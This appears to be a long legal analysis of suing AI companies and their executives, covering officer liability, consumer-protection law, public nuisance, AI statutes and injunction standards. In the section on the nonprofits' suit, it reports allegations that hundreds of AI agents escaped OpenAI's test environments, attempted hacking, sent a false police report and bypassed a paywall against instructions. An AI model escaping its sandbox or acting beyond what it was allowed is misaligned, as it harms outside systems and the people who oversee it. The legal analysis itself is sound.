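The most useful ruling for executives came in the litigation over social media and children's mental health, which Insurance Journal (2024) describes as more than 1,000 suits against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner. Twenty-five of the suits also accused Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of directing the company's efforts to conceal the risks. According to Deccan Herald's *Meta's Zuckerberg not liable in lawsuits over social media* (2024), the plaintiffs called him the "guiding spirit" behind the concealment and said he had ignored repeated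 internal warnings. "Guiding spirit" comes from earlier cases in which courts held officers liable because they were at the center of a company's wrongdoing.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims against Zuckerberg in two stages. In April 2024, Courthouse News notes, she rejected the argument that he was directly liable because his knowledge of Meta's products and his public prominence gave him a personal duty to disclose the risks. In November she rejected the claims based on his role as a corporate officer because the plaintiffs had not said specifically what he did, writing that "[c]ontrol of corporate activity alone is insufficient."

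The choice of law matters here because control of the unlawful activity would have been enough for an injunction under the FTC's test. The claims against Meta continued, and the ruling left room for a stronger case against Zuckerberg. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits* quotes the judge as saying that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, might reveal "a more active participation and direction" by him.

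New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta and Zuckerberg after an undercover investigation into child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms. Fortune (2024) reported that a judge dropped Zuckerberg from the case in May 2024 but let the claims against Meta go ahead. The dispute over Zuckerberg was mainly about whether a New Mexico court had jurisdiction over a California executive. Florida could lose Altman as a defendant in the same way, even under a statute that makes personal responsibility easier to prove.

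#### The founders of Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites to build a facial-recognition service, which it sold mainly to police. People in the photographs sued the company and its founders, Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz, largely under an Illinois law on biometric data. They alleged that the two men had personally helped create and run the business. In February 2022, Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman let most of the claims proceed, including claims against the founders, on the ordinary principle that officers are liable for wrongs they personally take part in.

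The founders' direct role in a young company probably made this easier to allege than Zuckerberg's role at Meta did. But the plaintiffs settled for a 23 percent stake in Clearview, and the judge approved the settlement in 2025. No court decided after a trial whether the founders were liable.

The most important limit on Clearview's deployment came from a different lawsuit, in which the American Civil Liberties Union sued only the company. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. Critics of personal orders can reasonably cite this settlement as evidence that suing the company is enough.

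#### The founders of Character.AI

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. She alleged that Google had considered the founders' chatbot too risky to release, and that they had left and started their own company to bring the technology to the public.

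If true, this is strong evidence of participation, because they founded the company to deploy the product. But the founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and gave her time to gather evidence on jurisdiction. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any ruling on whether the founders were personally responsible.

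#### Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann

In January 2026, music publishers including Concord and Universal sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reports that they also named its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Benjamin Mann as defendants. The publishers are seeking more than $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs. They allege that Anthropic obtained pirated lyrics by torrenting, or downloading files from other users' computers.

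Mann allegedly downloaded files himself, while Amodei allegedly directed employees to do it. In April, the publishers dropped their claim that Anthropic had contributed to infringement by others and brought it against Amodei and Mann instead. *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) connects the change to a recent ruling that this kind of liability requires intent. The publishers seem to have thought they could prove two individuals' intent more easily than a company's.

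In August, Amodei asked the court to dismiss the separate claim that he had infringed copyright directly. His lawyers said the publishers had alleged "zero facts of any unlawful copying by Dr. Amodei himself", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports the publishers' reply that a chief executive who authorizes or directs copying is directly liable for it.

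The judge has since dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to revise their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Amodei had not challenged the claim that he contributed to other people's infringement, so that claim presumably continues. If the judge accepted his argument, she applied a narrower rule than the usual tort rule, which covers people who direct a wrong as well as those who carry it out.

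#### The Florida State University shooting

Only some of the lawsuits over the 2025 shooting name Altman as a defendant. In May 2026, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued 11 OpenAI entities and the gunman, Phoenix Ikner, but not Altman. Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins, who were injured, named him in separate suits filed on July 14.

Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) names Altman in four negligence claims but not in the claims for product liability and aiding and abetting. Mall seeks damages, but for now she does not seek punitive damages from Altman. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) makes many of the same allegations. Neither plaintiff is trying to stop a deployment.

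Mall alleges that Altman directed or approved important decisions about ChatGPT and, on information and belief, that he helped overrule or minimize safety concerns. Her specific examples are statements he allegedly made in 2022 and 2023 about safety approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, although much of her case is about the later GPT-4o. She also says Altman was briefly removed in 2023 because he tried to weaken safety features, but a few paragraphs later she says the board cited a lack of candor.

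Her claim that Altman negligently let Ikner keep using ChatGPT looks particularly weak. She alleges that all the defendants knew or should have known how Ikner was using it, but she describes nothing that would have alerted Altman to one student's conversations. Under the *White* decision, his overall responsibility for the product would not make up for that omission. The court initially assigned Mall's and Askins's cases to different judges, so nearly identical allegations could produce different results. Neither judge appears to have ruled on the claims against Altman.

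### Knowledge under English law

English law protects executives somewhat more. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered the liability of Kashif and Bushra Ahmed, two directors of a clothing company. The company had infringed the trademarks of the Beverly Hills Polo Club brand by selling goods under the name "Santa Monica Polo Club". A company can infringe a trademark without knowing it. The lower courts had held the Ahmeds liable too, because they had helped bring about the infringement.

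The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A person who causes or helps a company to commit a wrong is liable only if they know the essential facts that make the company's conduct wrongful, though they do not need to know that the conduct is unlawful. The trial judge had not found that the Ahmeds knew those facts, so they were not liable.

Suppose a chatbot unlawfully collects data from children. Under this rule, an executive who approved the service would be personally responsible only if they knew that children were using it and that it was collecting their data, but they would not need to know that a law prohibited this. The requirement is a bigger obstacle to damages than to an injunction, because a claimant seeking an injunction can send the executive the evidence first and sue only if the practice continues. By then, the executive would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

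### Three officers and a failed test

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot for teenagers, which it advertises as "tested and safe". In the final safety test, the model gives detailed advice on self-harm in 5 percent of conversations about depression, ten times the company's own limit. The chief executive reads the result and approves the release. The head of safety objects in writing. The president, a co-founder who no longer works on products, has no power to approve or stop anything and does not hear about the test.

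If the release would be both negligent and deceptive, the tests give the following results. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, however, would apply only if a suitable statute covered the chatbot.

| Test | Chief executive, who approved | Head of safety, who objected | President in title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ex parte Young*, by analogy | Meets it | Meets it only if the job includes carrying out or blocking releases | Does not meet it |
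| Participation rule | Liable | Not liable, unless they later help with the release | Not liable |
| Consumer protection: injunction | Liable | Liable if they could have blocked the release | Probably not liable, but may have to rebut the title |
| Consumer protection: money | Liable | Liable if they could have blocked the release, because they knew the result | Not liable |
| Responsible corporate officer | Liable | Liable if they had the power to stop the release and did not use it | Not liable |
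| English rule on helping a company's wrong | Liable if they also knew about the advertising | Not liable | Not liable |

The chief executive is the obvious defendant under every test. The head of safety's written objection protects them in tort, but under consumer-protection law it also proves that they knew the advertising was false. If they had a veto but only wrote a memo, they could be ordered to pay.

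Naming safety staff as defendants could discourage them from putting warnings in writing or accepting real authority over releases. A sensible plaintiff would call the head of safety as a witness rather than sue them, because an injunction against the one officer who tried to prevent the release would achieve very little.

### When many people share the decision

Deployment decisions usually involve many people. One team tests the model, a committee reviews the results, a product manager sets the date, and an engineer releases the system. The chief executive may see only a one-page summary. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a "many hands" problem, in which a company causes harm but so many people were involved that nobody is clearly responsible. Krook focuses mainly on crimes committed through AI agents, and suggests making developers liable through corporate governance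 rules and strict liability offenses.

People who make a decision together can each be liable for the resulting tort. The condominium directors in *Frances T.*, for example, could not escape liability merely because they had acted as a board. The difficulty is proving what each person knew. The testers may have known about the failure but been unable to stop the release, while the executive who approved it may never have seen the test result.

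When the company is the defendant, a court can sometimes let the jury combine what different employees knew. A federal appeals court allowed this in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where the jury had to decide what the bank knew. Courts do not normally attribute that combined knowledge to one officer. The company is usually the better defendant when a harmful release results from poor communication rather than a deliberate choice.

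The authority-to-control test works better than the participation rule here, because someone can almost always withdraw the product. A developer might give that power to a safety committee, but a chief executive who can also order a withdrawal still has control.

A regulator can also assign responsibility in advance. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC required Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers to certify regularly that the company was following its privacy program. A false certification could expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. A similar order for an AI developer could require a named executive to certify the safety tests before each release, so that executive could not claim that someone else was responsible for the decision.

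Without such an arrangement, plaintiffs often need internal documents to describe an executive's role, but they may not get them until the case is under way. Suing the company first can produce those documents. The music publishers got much of their evidence about Amodei and Mann from filings in an earlier lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic. A plaintiff who needs a dangerous deployment stopped within days cannot wait that long, and will usually do better to seek the urgent order against the company and add the executive later.

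## Which laws make a deployment unlawful and allow an injunction

A court has no basis for stopping a deployment that breaks no law, even if an executive is fully responsible for it. This is the most difficult problem for the comparison with *Ex parte Young*. The Fourteenth Amendment already bound Edward Young when he tried to enforce Minnesota's railroad rates, and the Supreme Court let the railroad's shareholders rely on it. No similarly broad rule binds AI developers. A plaintiff has to find a legal duty that the deployment would breach, a right to sue over that breach, and a power for the court to grant an injunction instead of only damages or a fine.

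Many laws provide only part of what such a suit needs. Negligence law, for instance, lets injured people sue, but they can usually get only damages. Jane Doe feared for her life, so she had good reason to ask for an injunction instead.

A plaintiff with general worries about AI has a much harder case. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court for a temporary restraining order that would keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI demonstrated the safety measures it had called for. The essay relies on warnings from AI leaders, including Altman. These warnings may help prove that a product is dangerous, but they do not create a legal duty to keep it off the market. Federal courts also require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and a fear shared by millions of people is usually not enough.

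### Where the right to sue in Ex parte Young comes from

Justice Peckham cited no statute that allowed the shareholders to sue Young. Judges and scholars have since disagreed about whether the shareholders' right to sue came from traditional equity, came from the Constitution, or was the Court's own invention. The source of the right affects how easily a court could extend it to suits against private defendants.

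In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), companies that cared for people with disabilities sued Idaho officials, claiming that the state paid them less than the federal Medicaid statute required. They argued that the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law superior to state law, gave them a right to sue. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that the ability to sue officials for an injunction is instead "the creation of courts of equity" and goes back to England.

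The majority also held that the companies could not use that older power, for two reasons. Congress had given the federal government its own remedy, withholding Medicaid money from the state, and the payment standard, which mentioned efficiency, economy and quality of care, was too broad for a judge to apply. Both objections would apply to a private plaintiff who sought an injunction under a vague AI safety statute that only a public agency enforces.

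If equity is the source, the comparison with private defendants works fairly well. Long before 1908, judges enjoined private people who polluted a neighbor's stream or infringed a patent. But they did so to protect rights the law already recognized, and the plaintiff in an AI case would have to identify such a right.

Federal judges also cannot create a new kind of injunction just because it would be useful. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), investors were suing a Mexican toll-road company over unpaid notes. They feared it would have nothing left by the time they won, so a judge forbade it to transfer certain assets. The Supreme Court reversed, again by five votes to four, because the English Court of Chancery would not have granted such an order in 1789. Scalia wrote that only Congress could authorize one. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought equity should be able to adapt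 to the speed of modern business. The Court applied the same historical test in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), when it stopped federal judges from issuing "universal" injunctions that protect people outside the case.

*Grupo Mexicano* was a dispute between private parties, so it applies directly to a federal lawsuit against an AI developer, but it does not bind the state courts where Florida and the San Francisco plaintiffs are suing.

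The comparison is much weaker if the right to sue comes from the Constitution itself. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, not private companies, so a right to enforce it would not help someone suing a developer that acts independently of the state. *Armstrong* also rejected the argument that the Supremacy Clause creates a right to sue.

The remaining possibility is that judges developed the right themselves. In *The Ex Parte Young Cause of Action*, Oldham, Steene and Tienken (2026) argue that courts at the time of the Founding would not have recognized it, and that it grew gradually from equitable common law. This history might help plaintiffs, because judges who created one right to sue might create another, but Oldham, a federal appeals judge, and his colleagues also point out that modern federal courts are skeptical of rights to sue that have no basis in a statute.

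If this history is correct, the right to sue that the Court accepted in Ex parte Young in 1908 might fail the test it set in 1999. The Court has not drawn that conclusion, and in 2021 it let part of the Texas abortion providers' case go ahead. But it is far less likely to create a new right against private companies when the historical basis for the existing one is uncertain.

### The available laws

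In practice, a plaintiff needs a statute or an established tort. The table compares the main candidates, including SB 1047, a California bill that never became law.

| Law | What it requires or forbids | Who can seek an injunction | Could the order name an executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDUTPA (Florida) | No unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices in trade | The state, or anyone "aggrieved" | Yes |
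| UCL (California) | No unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Public prosecutors, or a person who lost money or property | Yes, if personally involved |
| Public nuisance | No unreasonable interference with a public right | Public officials, and usually private people with a special injury | Yes, if personally involved |
| FTC Act, section 13(b) | No unfair or deceptive practices | Only the FTC | Yes |
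| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots must have safeguards against self-harm content | A person injured by a violation | Uncertain, because the duty falls on the "operator" |
| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents | Probably the attorney general, through the UCL | Only through the UCL |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar publication and reporting duties | The attorney general, through a general statute on repeated illegality | Only through the general statute |
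| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | The attorney general, through the state's consumer-fraud statute, if safety claims are misleading | Only through the consumer-fraud statute |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The attorney general | The duty fell on the developer |

The older and more general laws offer the best access to an injunction, while the newer laws written for advanced AI mostly require paperwork.

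### Consumer-protection statutes

FDUTPA supplies the duty, the right to sue and the injunction, but it does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. Some of Florida's most serious allegations concern suicides and a shooting. OpenAI could argue that those harms belong in the negligence and product-liability counts, under which the state cannot get the injunction it wants. Florida's best reply is that seeking an order about how OpenAI markets ChatGPT is not a claim for anyone's injury. That reply is convincing for an order against misleading safety claims, but less so for an order to change the chatbot's design, because the injuries would be the reason for that order.

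California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is more flexible because a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. Under section 17203, a court can enjoin anyone who engages, has engaged or "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. That would include a developer that has announced an unlawful release.

Section 17204 limits who may sue. Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public. Voters then restricted private suits to people who have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. Public prosecutors do not have to show a loss.

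If a developer released a powerful model without publishing the safety report that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 and could probably seek an injunction under the UCL, on the ground that the omission is an unlawful business practice. A subscriber who would not have paid for the model had the report been public might also have standing, but someone who only finds the model frightening would not.

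The subscriber would also have to overcome the objection that only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. But in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let customers use the UCL to enforce a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under it. A California court is therefore more likely than a federal court applying *Armstrong* to let a private plaintiff sue over a duty that a public agency normally enforces. The suit would still fail if the legislature had barred such suits or expressly permitted the conduct.

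The UCL also forbids "unfair" practices, even if they break no other law. California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, while others look for a connection to a policy that the legislature has already adopted. The balancing test would give a judge more room to stop a dangerous deployment, but would also require the judge to estimate the benefits of a product that millions of people use.

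Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC ask a court to enjoin any person who "is violating, or is about to violate" the laws it enforces. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency cannot use this section to recover money. It can still seek an order about future conduct, much like the relief that *Ex parte Young* allows. The FTC could seek such an order over a false safety claim without a new AI statute.

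The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). In October the agency reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI. If it decides not to sue, nobody else can sue under section 13(b).

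Deception law can also give some force to voluntary promises. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September has no penalties, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Ignoring the accord would not by itself break the law. But if a company falsely advertised that outside experts had approved a model, the FTC or a state could ask a court to stop the advertisement, though the order would not necessarily stop the company from deploying the model.

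### Public nuisance

Public nuisance originally covered problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. It appeals to people who want to restrain AI because the usual remedy is an order to end the interference, and the plaintiff does not need a statute about AI. California defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything "injurious to health" or an obstruction to the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

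Courts have used this law against named individuals. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), California's Supreme Court upheld an injunction that barred alleged members of a San Jose gang from gathering in a four-block neighborhood, among other things. The city did not have to prove that each person named in the order had committed a crime. But the court also said that the legislature decides what counts as a public nuisance in California, and that judges cannot enjoin conduct outside the statutory definition just because they find it harmful.

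*State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021) shows how a public nuisance claim can fail against a company that sells a product. Oklahoma had accused Johnson & Johnson of causing a public nuisance by misleadingly marketing opioid painkillers. After a 33-day trial, a judge ordered the company to pay $465 million toward treatment and other programs. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed. It thought the state was trying to turn nuisance into a general law of dangerous products, and gave three main reasons.

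The court first objected that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right. A patient's interest in not receiving a harmful drug is an individual one, even if many patients share it. This objection is a serious problem for claims that ChatGPT harms its users, because they resemble ordinary product-liability claims. Public nuisance fits better where an AI system harms people who never chose to use it, for example by disrupting a hospital's computers.

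The court also reasoned that Johnson & Johnson no longer controlled its drugs once it had sold them. Doctors prescribed them, and patients sometimes misused them. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers still controls it, and can change it or switch it off for every user on the same day. But a developer that has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, is in much the same position as the drug company. An order against it could stop further publication but could not recall existing copies.

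Finally, the justices worried that a manufacturer could remain liable indefinitely for products it had sold decades earlier. That concern is weaker when a plaintiff asks only for an injunction, because the defendant can comply by ending the practice.

The Oklahoma decision does not bind other states, and California courts have been more generous to plaintiffs. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. A plaintiff there could compare an AI developer's safety advertising with the paint companies' promotion, but would need proof that the developer knew about the particular danger. A chief executive's general remarks about the risks of AI may not be specific enough.

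Under an unusual Florida rule, any citizen of a county can sue in the state's name to enjoin certain nuisances and the people who maintain them, even without a special injury. But the statute that defines those nuisances mainly covers buildings and other places, so it fits a chatbot poorly.

### Statutes written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new advanced model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a judge for a temporary order, but the statute provides no such order against a dangerous model. A developer could publish every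 required document and still release a system that many experts consider unsafe.

SB 53 limits deployment in one indirect way, because a developer violates it by failing to follow its own framework. If the framework says the company will not release a model that can help design a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place, an earlier release would be unlawful. The attorney general might then be able to stop the release through the UCL. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so it can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little.

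New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, forbade a large developer to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the deployment ban and follows California's approach of publication and reporting. The attorney general can still use section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law to seek an injunction against anyone who repeatedly breaks the law in running a business. That power would help against a developer that kept hiding incidents, but it would not make a dangerous release unlawful.

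Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first among the states. The audits may matter more as evidence than as a restriction. With an auditor's finding that a developer skipped its own safety tests, a plaintiff could much more easily prove that the developer's safety claims were deceptive.

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The attorney general could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than whether they were used in risky settings.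 SB 53, which replaced it a year later, includes neither the prohibition nor the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

A narrower California statute, SB 243, comes closer to what plaintiffs need. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. Since January 2026, an operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees. A judge can ask to see the required protocol. But SB 243 would not settle whether the protocol was any good, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot may argue that its product is not a companion chatbot.

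Copyright law also imposes a duty, gives a right to sue and allows an injunction, and it covers individuals. In *Shakespeare v Anthropic* (2026), writers of textbooks, poetry and fiction accuse Anthropic of unlawfully downloading their books. A court can enjoin infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. But copyright law protects writers against copying, so a developer that paid for every book could still release a dangerous model.

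### The nonprofits' suit

The most ambitious attempt so far to combine existing laws into a ban on advanced AI is the suit that four nonprofits brought in San Francisco in November. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities. The four nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

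The groups begin with the July breach of Hugging Face, which Florida also cites. They allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's protected test environments and reached the internet, and that OpenAI found out only days later. Other agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged the July incident and that outside researchers have investigated parts of it. The factual case is therefore stronger than one based only on predictions.

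The groups argue that the companies' conduct is unlawful and unfair under the UCL and creates a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. The other columns below suggest which law best fits each practice and what a judge would probably question.

| Alleged practice | Law that fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems | Public nuisance | Work inside a company may not yet affect the public |
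| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | Public nuisance | No statute forbids it, and people disagree about the definitions |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Public nuisance | The judge must decide how likely a catastrophe is |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Computer-crime statutes | The statutes generally require knowledge or intent |
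| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Public nuisance | A system's ability to escape does not prove that it will |

The hacking claim is the strongest. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent prohibit unauthorized computer access, and both let victims seek an injunction. The companies can argue that they did not intend the intrusion, because the agents acted against the companies' instructions. But that defense weakens after each incident, because a developer that deploys the same kind of agent again, knowing that earlier ones broke into outside systems, will find it harder to claim that it did not expect the next intrusion.

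No specific statute prohibits the other four practices, so a claim against them depends on whether a judge will call them a nuisance or an unfair practice. Two of the four also concern development rather than deployment. Hetzscholdt thinks the groups tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as proof that nobody can control them. Society permits other complex systems that engineers do not fully understand, and regulators manage the danger through testing and monitoring. That comparison is less reassuring because no regulator tests AI models as thoroughly as aircraft.

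#### Standing

As private plaintiffs under the UCL, the groups must show that they lost money or property. Swenson reports that they say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms threatened by the companies' models. EconoTimes mentions the Irreplaceable Education Fund in particular.

California law gives this argument a reasonable chance. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could have standing because its staff had worked 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The work had to respond to a threat to the association's mission and be separate from preparing the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court said an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering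 information and campaigning against the defendant's actions.

The nonprofits still have to connect their spending to each company's unlawful conduct. An organization that moved staff to AI policy because the subject became important may not qualify. One that spent money helping a library recover from an agent's attack would have a better claim, and the library itself would have the strongest claim.

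#### Relief

The groups want two orders, EconoTimes reports. The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable system on the day of the complaint. The second would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. The groups are not asking for damages.

The main order, a freeze on more capable systems, does not match the evidence very well. The systems that allegedly hacked outside computers already existed when the groups sued, and the freeze would leave many of them in use. An order restricting agents' internet access during testing would address the July incident more directly. The groups would answer that the danger grows with capability, but that argument relies on predictions about future systems.

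Plaintiffs have a better argument that money would be an inadequate remedy. A judge is more likely to grant an injunction when nobody could pay for the damage afterward, and Anthropic warned investors in a filing before its stock-market debut that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover.

#### No executives

The groups quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI but sue none of them. This makes sense because an order against the companies would bind their officers anyway, and a chief executive's statements on a company's behalf can usually be used as evidence against it.

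Some of the quotations are also weak evidence. Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed, and the Hawaii resident who quoted it in Scientific American conceded that he was probably joking. Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" is more useful because he gave it while running Anthropic.

If the groups won, the omission would matter mainly if a founder left one of the companies and started a new developer.

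#### Status

Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of November 13, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a decision since.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October may have a better chance than the nonprofits. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). States enforcing their own consumer-protection laws usually don't need to show that they lost money, so they avoid the nonprofits' standing problem, but they still need a law that makes developing self-improving models unlawful.

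### What a statute would need

A legislature could close these gaps by creating a counterpart to the officer suit for AI deployments. Congress did something comparable in the Clean Water Act, which lets people affected by illegal pollution ask a court to stop it. They must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the polluter in court. The Supreme Court held in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) that they also cannot sue over violations that are entirely in the past, a limit that resembles the one in *Edelman*.

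For AI, the statute would need the following elements:

1. A duty that applies to deployment. For example, a developer could not release a model that had failed a specified safety test until it passed. A duty to be "reasonably safe" would leave the judge to write the standard.
2. A responsible executive. Each developer would have to designate someone with the power to halt a deployment, and that person's successor would automatically take their place in the lawsuit and the order. As in *Ex parte Young*, the plaintiff would not have to prove that the defendant was to blame.
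3. A right to sue for the attorney general and for people whom the deployment threatens with a specific injury. Those people should not have to lose money first, as they do under the UCL.
4. A power to enjoin a planned release as well as an existing service. Sixty days' notice would be far too long for a model that a company can release overnight, so the statute would need an exception for emergencies.
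5. No damages against the executive in this type of case. Since the order would not depend on blame, the executive should face a penalty only for disobeying it. People who wanted compensation could still use tort law.
6. A clear statement that the injunction is available in addition to any penalties an agency can impose. Without it, a developer could cite *Armstrong* and argue that the legislature meant the agency's remedy to be the only one.

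## Whether a court can write and enforce a stop order

Even if a deployment breaks a law that allows injunctions and the chief executive is personally responsible for it, a judge may refuse to stop it, because injunctions are discretionary. A judge who grants one must describe the forbidden conduct clearly enough for the executive to obey and for the court to punish disobedience.

### What the plaintiff still has to prove

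For preliminary injunctions, federal judges apply a test from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money could not make good later;
- the balance of hardships favors it;
- the order would be in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off Southern California because sonar can injure whales. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required a likelihood. It lifted the disputed restrictions because it thought the public interest in realistic training outweighed the harm, even if that harm was likely. A developer could make a similar argument about a model that hospitals depend on.

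The test for permanent injunctions comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A plaintiff who has won must still show irreparable injury, the inadequacy of damages, a favorable balance of hardships and no harm to the public interest. eBay had infringed a patent, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an appeals court's view that an injunction should almost always follow. A judge who finds an AI deployment unlawful can therefore award damages and leave the system running.

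*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows that a court order can fall quickly if the legal claim behind it is weak. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that Amazon could have used to block it. Amazon sued the company in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent.

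On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law*, 2026). The order also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal. At the June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding it (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

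The appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, and Perplexity had probably not broken either statute. The judges also thought the remaining parts of the test favored Perplexity. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, an injunction would burden the company and hold back an emerging technology. The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, with no reported penalty for Perplexity.

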